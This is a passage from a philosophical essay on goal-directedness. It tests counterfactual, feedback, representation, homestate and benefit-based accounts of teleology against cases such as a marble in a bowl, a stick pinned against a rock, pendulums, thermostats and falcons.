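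The marble therefore satisfies the counterfactual schema. Let *E* be the state of lying within 0.1 cm of the bottom, *I* the set of positions inside the rim, and *D* any small number of nudges that leave the marble in the bowl. From every position in *I*, and under any nudges allowed by *D*, the marble would reach *E*. Endless nudges would keep it from *E*, just as endless gusts would keep a falcon from reaching the pigeon it is chasing.

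The same formula could also roughly describe the blood's water concentration, if *x* is the number of percentage points by which that concentration differs from 90% and time is measured in longer units. No one could tell from the formula alone whether it described a marble, which has no goal, or an organ system that does.

### Pendulums, barriers and waterfalls

Bedau places the marble in a large class of what he calls equilibrium systems, which tend towards some steady state. Another example is a pendulum damped by friction or air resistance. When a gust of wind sets it swinging, it returns to its lowest point through smaller and smaller swings. Multiplying the marble's formula by a cosine roughly describes this motion. The bob crosses the lowest point repeatedly, but the exponential limits the size of its swings just as it limits the marble's distance from the bottom.

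Bedau also counts the endless swinging of a frictionless pendulum as a steady state. This example is weaker, because if a gust made the swing wider or narrower, nothing would restore its original width. The pendulum would keep only the very general state of swinging to and fro. The damped pendulum is enough for his purpose, however. He accepts that the system that regulates water in the blood is an equilibrium system with a goal. His "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes the pendulum but includes the blood's regulatory system.

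Garson used the marble as a counterexample to definitions like Kodaj's. Kodaj replies that the marble does not even pass the original test, because it is obviously not persistent. If someone put barriers inside the bowl until it resembled a maze, the marble would get stuck on its way down, whereas a rat would look for another route.

Kodaj is right about what the marble would do, but barriers are only one kind of disturbance. The marble rolls back after a nudge, even though a barrier stops it. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a room warm on a cold night, but nothing it does will warm the room if somebody has cut the wire to the boiler. If failing with one kind of obstacle shows that the marble has no persistence, the thermostat seems to have none either. Kodaj could require that a goal-directed thing find new routes around obstacles in space. Hunting animals would meet that requirement, but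 it makes little sense for a system whose task is to keep a temperature or a concentration steady.

A reviewer of Kodaj's paper suggested that a waterfall would count as goal-directed on his definition. Kodaj replies that a river diverted near its source would not curve back to fall over the same cliff, and that water dammed at the cliff would not flow around the dam to reach the pool below. The reply works because he has chosen the pool as the end-state. Most rivers would still reach the sea if diverted into the next valley, and water behind a dam rises until it runs over the top or escapes at the side. With the sea as its end-state, a river is plastic and gets past the kind of barrier that stops the marble.

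### The stick and its backwash

The bowl would have the same shape without the marble. A defender of the counterfactual account might therefore say that people refuse to call the marble's end-state a goal because the marble contributes nothing to it. That reply is harder to make about a stick pinned in a river.

The stick drifts downstream, brushes against a rock and obstructs the current. Some of the obstructed water washes back and holds the stick against the rock. The stick keeps producing this backwash for as long as it lies there, so it is one of the causes of its own staying in place.

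The case probably comes from Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, and is best known as a test of Larry Wright's formula for saying what a thing is for. It can also be used against the counterfactual account, since a stick that the water holds firmly would stay in place through many small disturbances. If a ripple swings one end of the stick out from the rock, that end catches more of the current, which pushes it back. The restoring force changes because the stick has moved, as the marble's velocity does. Yet hardly anyone would say that the stick is trying to stay where it is, or that it lies against the rock for the sake of lying there.

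### A stick that stays and a river that catches sticks

Two different facts could make it true that a stick would end up against a rock in a wide range of conditions: one about this stick, now that it is against the rock, and one about the river.

Suppose a rock stands in the middle of a wide, straight stretch of river. If someone dropped a hundred sticks into the water upstream, at points spread across the river, two might lodge against the rock. A stick that lodges there stays, so the counterfactuals about *keeping* the position are true. But it would have missed the rock if it had entered the water a little to the left, so most of the counterfactuals about *reaching* the position are false. The set *I* can contain only situations in which the stick is already at the rock or very close to it.

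Now suppose that another rock stands at a sharp bend, where the current sweeps ninety-five sticks in a hundred against it. The counterfactuals about reaching the rock are true here too, but they would be just as true of almost any other stick, and if someone pulled one out, the next to float down would take its place. We could naturally rewrite the schema with the river as the system *S* and the presence of some stick at the rock as the end-state *E*. The liberality objection applies to this version too, since nobody supposes that the river has the goal of collecting sticks. We still need to separate the two versions, because a pile of sticks at the bend is evidence about the river but very little evidence about any one stick.

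Moving an object elsewhere can show where its robustness comes from. A falcon released in an unfamiliar field will hunt there. A stick taken from the bend and thrown into another river goes wherever that river carries it, and Tugby notes that a ball taken out of its bowl will not travel back in. This suggests that the falcon's robustness comes from the falcon itself, while that of the stick and the ball depends on their surroundings. But the test does not give the defender a general answer, because kidneys regulate nothing on a laboratory bench. The system with the goal has to include the blood and muscles, so a critic can likewise include the rock and water with the stick, and the bowl with the marble. Bedau, for example, speaks of the "marble-plus-bowl system".

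### The argument premise by premise

With the stick as the example, the liberality objection has three premises:

1. On the counterfactual account, whatever a system would robustly reach or keep is one of its goals.
2. The stick would robustly stay pinned against the rock.
3. Staying pinned is not a goal of the stick.

If the account is correct and (2) is true, staying pinned is a goal of the stick, which contradicts (3). The critic accepts (2) and (3) and concludes that the account is false. A defender can deny that the stick's position is robust, accept that the stick has a goal, or revise the account in (1) by adding conditions on the mechanism that produces the end-state. The same argument works for the marble if "the bottom of the bowl" replaces "pinned against the rock".

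### How much the stick can withstand

Whether premise (2) is true depends on which disturbances *D* contains. Suppose *D* contains ripples, drifting leaves and changes of a tenth in the speed of the current. The force of the current on the stick varies roughly with the square of its speed, so a current that is a tenth slower still exerts about four-fifths of its former force. A stick that was firmly in place would stay there. If the current fell to half its speed, only a quarter of the force would remain, and the stick might roll free. A flood that covered the rock would carry the stick away, and a child could pick it up. If *D* includes all of these disturbances, (2) is false.

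If *D* is wide enough, the falcon fails too, so the defender needs an independent reason for choosing a range in which the falcon succeeds and the stick fails. Limiting *D* to the disturbances that each thing ordinarily meets may favor the stick instead. A stick in a quiet river may withstand 99 of every 100 bumps and eddies, while a young falcon may fail to catch 49 of every 50 pigeons it chases.

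Another suggestion is that a goal-directed system must be able to recover its end-state after losing it completely. A falcon that loses one pigeon looks for another, whereas the stick in mid-river floats away for good once it is knocked clear of its rock. This requirement excludes that stick, but not one that somebody lifts off the rock at the bend and drops a few metres upstream, because the current will sweep it back. It also doesn't exclude the marble, which returns from anywhere in the bowl.

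The defender has a fair case against (2) when a stick is barely held in place in the middle of a river. But the objection needs only one robust end-state that is not a goal, and the marble has one even if the stick does not. The weaker schema makes (2) even easier to satisfy, because it requires compensation for only some range of disturbances.

### Accepting that the marble has a goal

Premise (3) looks too obvious to need an argument, and most defenders of the behavioural account have accepted its equivalent for the marble. But Rosenblueth and Wiener, replying to critics in 1950, counted a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as goal-directed. Tugby suspects they would have said the same of a ball in a bowl.

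Tugby wonders why defenders should not accept that the ball is goal-directed. Plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so a defender can say that the ball is goal-directed to a low degree, because it returns only from a narrow range of positions inside the bowl. A homing missile is goal-directed to a much higher degree. On this view, people deny that the ball has a goal because it is so unlike the clearest examples of things that do. Tugby leaves his readers to judge the proposal. He adds that such counterexamples rest on intuitions about what falls under a concept, so it is hard to know whether they settle anything.

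He cites two philosophers of biology, Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock, for support. Babcock argued in 2023 that teleology is not confined to living things. If he is right, the critic cannot defend (3) just by pointing out that a stick is not alive. Saying that a marble has a goal to a small degree describes how it would move and implies nothing about desire. The proposal therefore does not revive the old idea that stones want to fall, which Hobbes ridiculed in 1651, in a passage that Kodaj quotes, because it treated heavy things as if they desired to be lower down.

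The proposal needs a way to measure degrees of goal-directedness, which is harder to find than the examples make it seem. Nagel's range of variations works for comparing systems of one kind, since a marble can return from further away in a bowl 20 cm across than in one 10 cm across. Distance is a poor way to compare different kinds of system, though. A boulder in a smooth crater a kilometre wide would roll back from hundreds of metres away, and a bacterium may follow a trace of sugar for only a few millimetres, yet few people would rank the boulder higher. Counting the kinds of disturbance a system copes with would put the missile above the marble, since the missile copes with wind, a turning target and changes in its own speed, and the marble only with being moved. But the count depends on what one treats as a single kind, and finer descriptions produce as many kinds as one likes, as Woodfield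 pointed out about starting conditions.

### Field theory

McShea could grant the marble a goal without weakening his theory. In 2012 he proposed that in all apparently goal-directed systems, a smaller thing moves within a larger structure that surrounds it and directs it generally, without fixing each step. He calls the larger structure a field. He and Babcock later described the view as an externalist teleology, because the direction comes from outside the thing that has the goal rather than from a special inner nature.

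A bacterium looking for food shows how a field produces plasticity and persistence. Sugar spreads from a source and forms a cloud in which the concentration rises towards the middle. The bacterium turns at random, but it swims for longer before turning when the concentration is increasing, so on average it moves towards the source. Because the cloud is far larger than the bacterium, the bacterium can follow the gradient from anywhere inside it. If a current knocks the bacterium off course, it is probably still inside the cloud and can follow the gradient from its new position. A bacterium outside the cloud has no gradient to follow and wanders.

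In these terms, the marble's formula describes a field. It assigns each position *x* in the bowl a velocity, −*x*/2, towards the bottom. The slope exists at every point whether or not the marble is there, which explains why the marble can start anywhere and why a nudge makes so little difference. The theory also covers goals that a system never reaches. If a cloud of sugar lingers after its source has gone, the bacterium will still swim towards the place where the food was, because the field directs it there.

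On field theory's externalist view, having a goal amounts to being directed by something larger. The fact that the current alone carries the stick to the bend in the river therefore no longer counts against the stick having a goal. The stick at the bend would be more goal-directed than the stick in mid-river, because the current guides it there from almost anywhere upstream, while the mid-river stick's surroundings direct it over only a few centimetres.

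Suppose two falcons, one hungry and one that has just eaten, sit side by side above the same pigeons. They have the same surroundings, but only the hungry one is about to hunt. The difference is inside the birds, so an externalist has to find a field there too. Hunger might be one, if it is a large-scale state of the bird that steers many smaller processes within it. McShea's definition allows this, since a field only has to contain the thing it directs. But hunger is then outside only the processes it steers, and the falcon as a whole is directed from within. A critic can say that this internal direction is the difference between falcons and marbles that the account was supposed to explain.

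### A concept that is true of nearly everything

Nagel did not count the marble as goal-directed. He accepted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium has plasticity and persistence. But he wrote, in a passage Bedau quotes, that if these were enough for having a goal, the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous".

His claim, taken literally, is an exaggeration. A ball on a level table stays wherever it is put. A pencil balanced on its point falls over at the slightest touch, and a burning log does not become whole again when the fire goes out. Even the most liberal version of the account would distinguish these from the marble. Someone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees can add that a property everything has may still be useful, as temperature is, because the degree matters.

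A better complaint, close to Nagel's, is that physicists already distinguish the marble from the balanced pencil by calling one equilibrium stable and the other unstable. If "has a goal" means only "tends towards a stable state", then biologists who say that a falcon dives in order to catch prey are only reporting a kind of stability, and the word "goal" adds nothing. Kodaj makes a related point about people who would call the repulsion between two electrons teleological. He grants that they can use the word that way, just as someone could use "leg" so that dogs have five. But the new use would not answer the question people were asking when they used the word in its old sense.

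This does not prove that (3) is true. Field theorists can reply that they have discovered something about the old question, as chemists did when they found that rusting and burning are the same kind of process. But they would then have to explain why marbles and falcons seem so different, just as chemists had to explain why rusting and burning did. A scale of degrees could explain this if anyone could say what the scale measures. Until someone can, we have better reason to accept (3) than the proposals for giving it up.

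Bedau's further objection to accepting all equilibrium systems concerns systems that have gone wrong. A thermostat with a bent part might hold a room at 26°C when the dial is set to 20°C. It returns the room to 26°C from above and below, so on the liberal account its goal is 26°C, and it pursues that goal perfectly. One might accept that the thermostat's goal has changed, but a similar conclusion is harder to accept for an animal whose diseased organs keep its blood at a steady but harmful concentration. A vet would say that the system was failing to reach its goal, whereas the account implies that it is reaching a new one. The objection applies to any account that identifies a system's goal by the state to which the system returns, even one that excludes marbles.

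### Goals in the eye of the beholder

A defender may grant that the marble and the falcon satisfy the same counterfactuals but argue that people's interests distinguish them. On this reply, which Bedau considers, a plastic and persistent system has a goal only relative to an appropriate human interest in its end-state. People care whether a falcon catches its prey or a room stays warm, but they seldom care whether a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl, so they do not think of the bottom as its goal.

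Bedau raises three objections to the idea that goals depend on human interest, in part following the philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter. First, it implies that no system had a goal before there were humans, but predators hunted for hundreds of millions of years before anyone took an interest in them. Second, people don't care about most of the goals that organisms have now. Some forms of life will surely never be discovered, and nobody takes an interest in their goals. Third, a person can care about an end-state that is not a goal. Someone may want a marble to return to the bottom of a bowl, perhaps because of a bet, but that does not give the marble a goal.

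A defender could answer the first two objections by appealing to *possible* interest. On this version, an extinct predator had goals and an undiscovered worm has them, because their behaviour is of a kind that would interest people if they saw it. But this makes the third objection worse, because almost any end-state could interest somebody. A physics teacher who times the marble with a stopwatch is already interested in where it stops.

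The word "appropriate" might exclude the gambler and the teacher, but only if someone can say which interests are appropriate. Defining them as interests in systems that really have goals would be circular. A more promising answer is that the interest must be in prediction. Attributing goals to a falcon helps people predict its behavior, because its nervous system is too complicated to follow in detail, but it doesn't help with a marble, whose position at every moment is given by a one-line formula. This explains why people talk about the two differently. However, it also makes having a goal depend on how much the observer can calculate. A falcon would lose its goals if an observer could calculate its flight from the state of its nerves and muscles, even though most people would say it was still hunting.

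## Adding conditions on the mechanism

A marble's position in a bowl and the water concentration of a mammal's blood can follow the same formula, though different mechanisms produce them. The marble is a lump of glass that rolls downhill, while the water concentration depends on kidneys and muscles, which do different jobs and could do them at other rates. Several defenders of the behavioural account have tried to use this difference to add a condition that excludes the marble but not the regulation of blood water. Tugby describes two main versions. One requires the variables that control the system to be independent of each other, and the other requires negative feedback.

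### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, said that the variables of a goal-directed system must be "orthogonal", meaning that, within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a roughly constant speed. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms and spin with the engine. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and open the valve.

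In a working engine, the spread of the arms depends on the speed, but only because somebody has connected the governor to the engine. If an engineer disconnects it, the laws of nature allow any engine speed with any spread of the arms. Nagel thought a pendulum was different. If a 1-kilogram bob hangs 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force of about 1.7 newtons, and the laws of mechanics allow no other value. Nagel added that if the relation between governor and engine were itself a law of nature, the engine would not count as goal-directed either.

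It is less clear which variables must be independent. The condition could apply to everything that affects the system, to the forces that restore the end-state, or to the relation between those forces and the disturbances. Bedau tries each reading, along with some amendments, and numbers the resulting conditions S1 to S6.

### Six conditions and the pendulums that defeat them

S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, which excludes the simple marble and the simple pendulum. But Bedau imagines other pendulums that satisfy it. In one, the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature and can't be calculated from the strength of gravity, so two independent variables govern the swing. Another hangs beneath a drifting balloon. Air pressure controls the balloon's height, and gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises (by about 0.3% at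 10 kilometres). Both pendulums still come to rest at the lowest point, and neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Most real pendulums also satisfy S1, because something such as air resistance always varies a little. So does a marble in a bowl that floats on a pond and rocks with the waves.

S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces. It excludes both pendulums because neither the rubber band's temperature nor the balloon's height helps bring the bob back. The kidneys and muscles pass, since each helps restore the blood's water concentration. But Bedau then places a magnet beneath a pendulum with a steel bob. Gravity and magnetism independently pull this bob back, so the magnetic pendulum also passes. S2 also seems to exclude Nagel's own example, because a governor corrects the engine's speed only through the steam supply.

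S3 adds that the independent restoring variables must be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together. Unfortunately, it also excludes the blood. The kidneys and muscles respond to the blood's water concentration and not to each other, so Bedau considers them no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Counting responses to the same quantity as coordination would let the magnetic pendulum pass again, because the pull of gravity and the pull of the magnet both depend on the bob's position.

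S4 requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring variables. This excludes all the pendulums, since the displacement of the bob determines the force that brings it back. But it also excludes the systems S4 was meant to keep, such as a healthy animal. When the animal drinks more, its kidneys have to remove more, and if their response had no relation to the disturbance, the system would not be persistent.

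Woodfield had made this criticism of Nagel, and S5 is Nagel's answer. It requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent, except for any balance between them that the system itself creates. The governor meets this condition because the engine's structure creates the balance, which disappears when an engineer disconnects the parts. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets it in the same way. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, so the balance came partly from the structure of the marble and bowl together.

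The parallel is not exact. After the engineer disconnects the governor, its arms still exist and could take any position while the engine runs at any speed. When the bowl shatters, the restoring force disappears, and nothing remains that could vary independently of the marble's position. A defender of S5 could therefore require that both variables still exist after the separation. This stricter version also has counterexamples. For example, a log floating on a pond might catch on a springy branch. When the wind pushes the log away from the bank, the branch bends and pulls it back. Once someone unhooks the log, it can float anywhere while the branch bends to any degree. The branch and the log meet the condition, as the governor and the engine do, but the log isn't trying to get back to the bank.

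S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. This plausibly excludes the marble but still admits the kidneys, a guided missile and a woodpecker searching for grubs. Bedau objects that a pendulum can be made complicated enough to meet the condition and still have no goal. He imagines combining the balloon, the rubber band and the steel bob, adding a battery-powered electromagnet, and hanging the whole device from the bob of a second pendulum. He then makes the causes more remote by putting everything in a gravity-free chamber, powering the electromagnet from a waterfall far outside, and letting the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge control the chamber's temperature.

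### Whether complexity is ever enough

Bedau concludes that a pendulum never becomes goal-directed through added complexity. He thinks the conditions fail because they look for a difference in quantity, such as more variables or longer causal chains, where the real difference is one of kind. (His own candidate for that difference is value.)

The elaborate pendulum supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because most of its complications are not part of the connection that S6 describes. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but the traffic does not change when the bob moves. The waterfall supplies current wherever the bob is. When the bob swings aside, the magnet still pulls it back directly. The connection would be indirect only if the bob's displacement set off the long chain of causes that brought it back.

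Suppose a camera follows the steel bob and a computer uses the images to adjust the current in a ring of electromagnets until the bob returns to the centre. If one magnet fails, the computer sends more current to the others. This apparatus is still a pendulum with extra parts, but it is much less obvious that it has no goal. It resembles a guided missile, which Bedau accepts as goal-directed. He could reply that people assume somebody wants the bob at the centre, which would support his own view about value. Even so, the pendulums he describes do not show that no arrangement of parts could make a pendulum goal-directed.

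The individual cases also don't establish the general conclusion. Neither a magnet nor a rubber band turns a pendulum into a goal-seeker, but some series of additions still might, just as losing many thousands of hairs makes a person bald even though losing one doesn't. Bedau refers to a separate, general argument that no condition on a system's organisation could succeed. Without that argument, the failure of six conditions doesn't rule out that a seventh would work.

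Someone who believes that goal-directedness comes in degrees will disagree with Bedau even earlier. On that view, the simple pendulum already has a goal to a very low degree, and the magnet raises the degree slightly by helping the bob withstand stronger winds. Bedau's verdict that neither pendulum has a goal is an intuition that most people share but this opponent does not. But Bedau's examples do count against measuring the degree by complexity, because the traffic makes the pendulum more complicated without helping to keep the bob in place.

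### Negative feedback

The apparatus with the camera works by negative feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues treated as the defining feature of teleological behaviour in 1943. The philosophers Frederick Adams (1979) and Faber (1986) based their accounts of goals on the same idea. Tugby says that marbles and pendulums clearly have no feedback mechanism. He also considers feedback compatible with Nagel's condition, because it is hard to think of a feedback system in which the laws of nature make the controlling variables depend on one another.

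In a loose sense, however, the marble in syrup does have negative feedback, because its velocity at each moment depends on its margin of error, the distance from the bottom. To exclude the marble, the condition must require that one part detect the error and send a signal that controls another part. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both defenders and critics of the 1943 account had accepted the concept of feedback largely on intuitive grounds.

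When the Earth warms, rain dissolves certain rocks faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet over many thousands of years. If a feedback loop between distinct parts were enough for having a goal, the Earth would have the goal of keeping its temperature steady. Tugby might accept this conclusion, since he suggests at the start of *Teleology* that the water and rock cycles may be goal-directed systems. Anyone who finds it as implausible as a marble having a goal has to adopt the stricter reading, which requires a detector and a signal.

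The thermostat meets that requirement, but the marble does not. A homing pigeon also meets it, because it corrects its course using what it senses on the way. But if somebody has demolished the pigeon's loft since it left, no signal can come from the target. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On that view, the pigeon gets its feedback by sensing the landscape it flies over, so the missing loft does not break the loop. But then the pigeon's goal would seem to be seeing or smelling its home, rather than being there.

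Cases from Ehring further challenge the feedback condition. Tugby cites Ehring's lottery example among the reasons to doubt that goal-directed behaviour must be plastic and persistent. Feedback guides someone who wants to win the lottery to the shop counter, but after they buy the ticket, nothing corrects the course of events towards the prize. If winning is still the goal of the purchase, a process can have a goal without feedback from it. Feedback may also fail to identify the goal, since the corrections that Ehring's bird of prey makes in flight lead only to a wound.

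In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele cite Adams's 1986 reply to Ehring and warn that critics who overlook the different forms of feedback misjudge what feedback models can explain. Distinguishing between these forms may help the models explain movements too fast for the senses to correct, such as the snake's strike that the 1943 definition excluded. It doesn't help with the lottery, because no form of feedback connects the buyer to the draw.

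Some systems also hold a state steady by acting before any error occurs. A heating system with an outdoor sensor can turn up the boiler when the night gets cold, before the room has begun to cool. It compensates for the disturbance without using feedback from the room's temperature. A theorist who requires feedback has to say that this system has no goal, although it may control the temperature better than a thermostat does.

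### A representation of the goal

To account for goals that a system never reaches, Adams and Faber also required the system to contain an internal representation of its goal. In Adams's version, as Tugby reports it, the feedback comes from a representation of the target rather than the target itself. A thermostat's dial position, for example, might represent its target temperature. Scientists can then search for a chemical element that does not exist, because they represent it, and a pigeon can head for a demolished loft. The condition also seems to give the right result for the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 26°C with the dial at 20°C. If the dial represents 20°C, the thermostat is failing to reach its goal and has not acquired a new one.

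This last advantage depends on where the representation is. Tugby points out that it must belong to the device itself, whereas the number on a dial means something only to the people who read it. Suppose the dial has slipped on its spindle, and turning it to 20 sets the switch to open at 26°C. Nothing in the working parts corresponds to 20°C. If the switch setting is the representation, then the thermostat's goal is 26°C and it reaches that goal, so the liberal account's bad result returns.

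Tugby's main objection is that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything. A representation can be about something that does not exist, as the scientists' idea of the element is, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. Franz Brentano regarded it as the mark of the mental, and a thermostat has nothing like a mind. Talk of its representations may therefore be only a metaphor, as Woodfield thought. The objection also threatens the attempt to explain goals in non-teleological terms, because intentionality may itself be a kind of directedness towards an end.

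Adams and Mele have a partial answer, since they favour Fred Dretske's theory of how states acquire content from the information they carry. A metal strip that bends as the room warms carries information about temperature without any help from a mind. But in the technical sense Adams and Mele adopt, a signal cannot carry false information. When the room is colder than 20°C, the dial cannot carry the information that the room is at 20°C. Information therefore explains how the strip can register the present temperature more easily than how the dial can stand for a temperature the room has not reached.

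Even if some simple devices have representations, the condition may exclude the system in the blood. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which the water concentration exceeds 90%. Suppose the kidneys remove 10 + 2*d* units of water an hour and the muscles release 10 − *d*. The two rates are equal only when *d* is zero, so the concentration settles at 90%, as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl. In this simplified model, no part of the animal stores the figure 90 or compares anything with it.

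Nagel's example simplifies the work of the physiologist Walter Cannon. Real physiology is more complicated and does not obviously work like a thermostat. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2025) traces the picture of organisms as devices with setpoints to the cyberneticists rather than to Cannon. In psychology, *Emotion Regulation* (2019) argues that negative feedback is sufficient for regulation when an emotional response fades through habituation or satiety, even though no representation of a goal drives the process.

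The marble fails the representation condition, and the verdict on the thermostat depends on whether Adams or Tugby is right about the dial. The pigeon is the best candidate, because it can set off for home when home is far out of sight. But Okasha notes that animal cognition researchers use "goal-directed" for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal state, and they disagree about whether any non-human animal is capable of such behaviour.

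### Homestates

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru proposes a condition that requires neither a feedback loop nor a representation. He starts with attractors, which are sets of states in which a system tends to end up from many initial conditions. An attractor is a "homestate" only if the system tends towards it partly because the system itself is disposed to adjust to its circumstances. The name refers to homing pigeons, which find their way back from many places, even after strong winds have blown them off course. A homestate can be a relation to the surroundings, as being at home is for the pigeon, and a system can have several homestates that conflict. An antelope's homestates include safety and a full stomach, and at a watering hole it may have to risk one for the other.

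The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry drew the underlying distinction in 1917 with the example of a candle flame. The flame returns to its upright shape after a draught bends it, but only because the surrounding air pushes the hot gas upwards, not because the flame adjusts to the draught. Capraru excludes the ball in a bowl for the same reason. A target-seeking missile has a homestate because its own adjustments help bring it to the target.

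If the bowl counts as part of the system, however, the push of its sides is no longer an outside force. A better test is whether the system's internal state has to change for it to recover. The marble has no homestate by this test, because it is the same inside wherever it lies and the bowl keeps its shape. A thermostat (with its heater) does have one, because its switch has to open and close to keep the room at the chosen temperature. So does the pigeon, which would miss its home if it kept the same heading after a gust. The kidneys also pass, since they have to change the rate at which they remove water.

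The heating system with the outdoor sensor fails the feedback condition but passes this test, because Capraru allows adjustments made in anticipation. But the log on the pond also passes if the branch counts as part of the system. The branch must bend to pull the log back, so the system recovers by changing internally. Capraru could reply that bending under a load is not an adjustment, but he would then need a definition of adjustment that includes the switch and excludes the branch.

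Such a definition might come from work on control in living things. The philosopher of science William Bechtel describes control mechanisms that use information about the organism and its environment to alter how other mechanisms work. A thermostat's switch does something similar when it turns a boiler on or off. The branch only pulls and does not alter how any other mechanism works.

Capraru coined the word "homestate" to avoid suggesting that homestates are goals. He holds that evolution by natural selection has homestates, because it tends to make organisms better adapted. For example, plants moved to a dry region may evolve leaves that lose less water. If someone kept removing the best-adapted plants, adaptation would slow, but Capraru expects it would eventually recover. He still denies that evolution is teleological, because he thinks teleology requires the right kind of causal history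 as well as adjustment.

Bechtel's description also includes more than information and control, since he says that control mechanisms make other mechanisms produce results "appropriate to the circumstances". A faulty thermostat that keeps switching the boiler on in a hot room still uses information to control another mechanism. The result is inappropriate only if the room should be cooler, and the wiring alone does not determine what temperature the room should be.

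## Value, history and self-maintenance as the missing ingredient

If neither a thermostat's behaviour nor its wiring determines what temperature the room should be, the thermostat's goal must depend on something else. Bedau thinks goals depend on benefit. Others think they depend on the history that explains why a thing is there, or on whether a system's activity keeps the system in existence.

### Benefit

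Bedau proposes that a stable system lacks a goal if the behaviour that keeps it stable is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs, and the people who run a steam engine benefit from its governor. Water flowing downhill may benefit someone, but it need not. Bedau treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. He allows that the benefit need not be real if an appropriate person believed in it or intended it, so a thermostat that heats an empty house can still have a goal.

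Bedau's main argument starts from an imaginary creature with a bowl-shaped organ that contains something like a marble. The creature stays balanced as long as the marble remains at the bottom, so the marble's movement contributes to the creature's goal of keeping its balance. People might also use an ordinary marble and bowl to measure how stable a surface is, and the marble would then contribute to their goal. In both cases the marble moves as it would in any other bowl, but Bedau counts it as part of a goal-directed system because its movement now provides a benefit.

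A critic could say that the larger system makes the difference, rather than the benefit. Bedau replies that a solar system full of planets, moons and comets might contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal, which shows that complexity isn't enough. But the creature also differs from the solar system in that it keeps itself alive, and its ancestors presumably survived because they had such organs. The example therefore leaves open whether benefit, history or self-maintenance gives the marble its role.

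In Bedau's sense, *X* is good for *Y* if, roughly, three conditions hold:

1. *Y* is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
2. *Y*'s good is independent of any value that a third party places on *Y*.
3. *X* promotes *Y*'s interests or is part of them.

Something can help a thing persist without being good for it. Water is good for a plant because it makes the plant better off, even though the plant has no attitude towards water. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for the vortex, which has no interests and can't be better or worse off. Being good for something also doesn't depend on human interest. An undiscovered worm still benefits from its food, so Bedau's proposal avoids his own objections to the view that goals depend on the observer.

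On this account, a stick pinned against a rock by its own backwash has no goal. Bedau lists sticks and stones among the things that have no good of their own, and nothing else has to benefit from the stick staying where it is. But suppose a minnow shelters from the current behind the stick. The minnow has interests and benefits from this robust end-state, yet the stick still isn't trying to stay there. The example doesn't refute Bedau, who offers only a necessary condition, but it shows that a full account must also say how the benefit has to be connected to the behaviour.

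The necessary condition also has difficulties. Suppose the food at the centre of a rat's maze has become poisonous without anyone knowing. The rat still runs the maze to eat the food, although eating it will do the rat no good. Bedau's allowance for mistaken beliefs helps only if the rat can have the right kind of belief. He could say instead that eating *usually* benefits rats, but then the goal of this run depends on what happens on other occasions, and perhaps on the past.

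### Facts, values and circles

One worry about Bedau's proposal is that science describes a world of facts without values. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, whom Bedau quotes, wrote that observers project value onto natural things through their feelings, and that nothing would be good or bad if all consciousness disappeared. If goals require value, as Bedau proposes, then goals would seem to disappear along with consciousness.

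Bedau gives three replies. First, his proposal links goals to value without saying what value is, so someone who believes that people project values can say the same of goals. Second, the relevant value is not ethical. Biologists can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier, even though water is neither just nor fair to the plant. Third, philosophers no longer agree that facts and values are sharply distinct, so a critic can't assume that they are. The second reply is the most useful, because the first might make goals depend on observers. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, goes further and rejects the thesis that all scientific facts are value-free. He argues that functional explanations are evaluative and that biologists use them all the time.

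The proposal may also be circular. Many philosophers since Aristotle have explained a thing's good in terms of its natural function or end, and Bedau explains ends in terms of what is good. He replies that the circle arises only for someone who accepts both theories, and perhaps not even then, depending on their details. Even if it does arise, he says, the two theories could be informative together, since a person can understand what a goal is without noticing that it involves value.

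That last answer grants too much for the present question, which is how to separate the falcon from the marble without already relying on the idea of a purpose. Bedau separates them by saying that falcons have interests and marbles do not, and he admits that explaining why plants have interests and solar systems lack them would take a theory of value. If the explanation is that plants grow and repair themselves for the sake of certain ends, it relies on purpose again. Two ways to avoid this are to say that a thing's nature determines what is good for it, or to derive its interests from how it keeps itself going.

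### There because of what it does

A benefit can also be a coincidence. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, gives an example from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Larger fruit flies are better at avoiding drying out. In one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are also the dry ones, so the flies grow larger where size helps them most. Around Puerto Rico, the warm places are the dry ones, so the same chemistry makes the flies smaller there, which leaves them more prone to drying out. The Middle Eastern flies respond to a threat in a way that benefits them, but Godfrey-Smith denies that their metabolism has the function of adjusting their size to the humidity. The effect follows inevitably from how flies are built and only happens to suit the local climate.

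Larry Wright's account of functions, first published in 1973, was meant to separate functions from lucky benefits of this kind. It says that the function of *X* is *Z* if and only if

1. *X* is there because it does *Z*, and
2. *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there.

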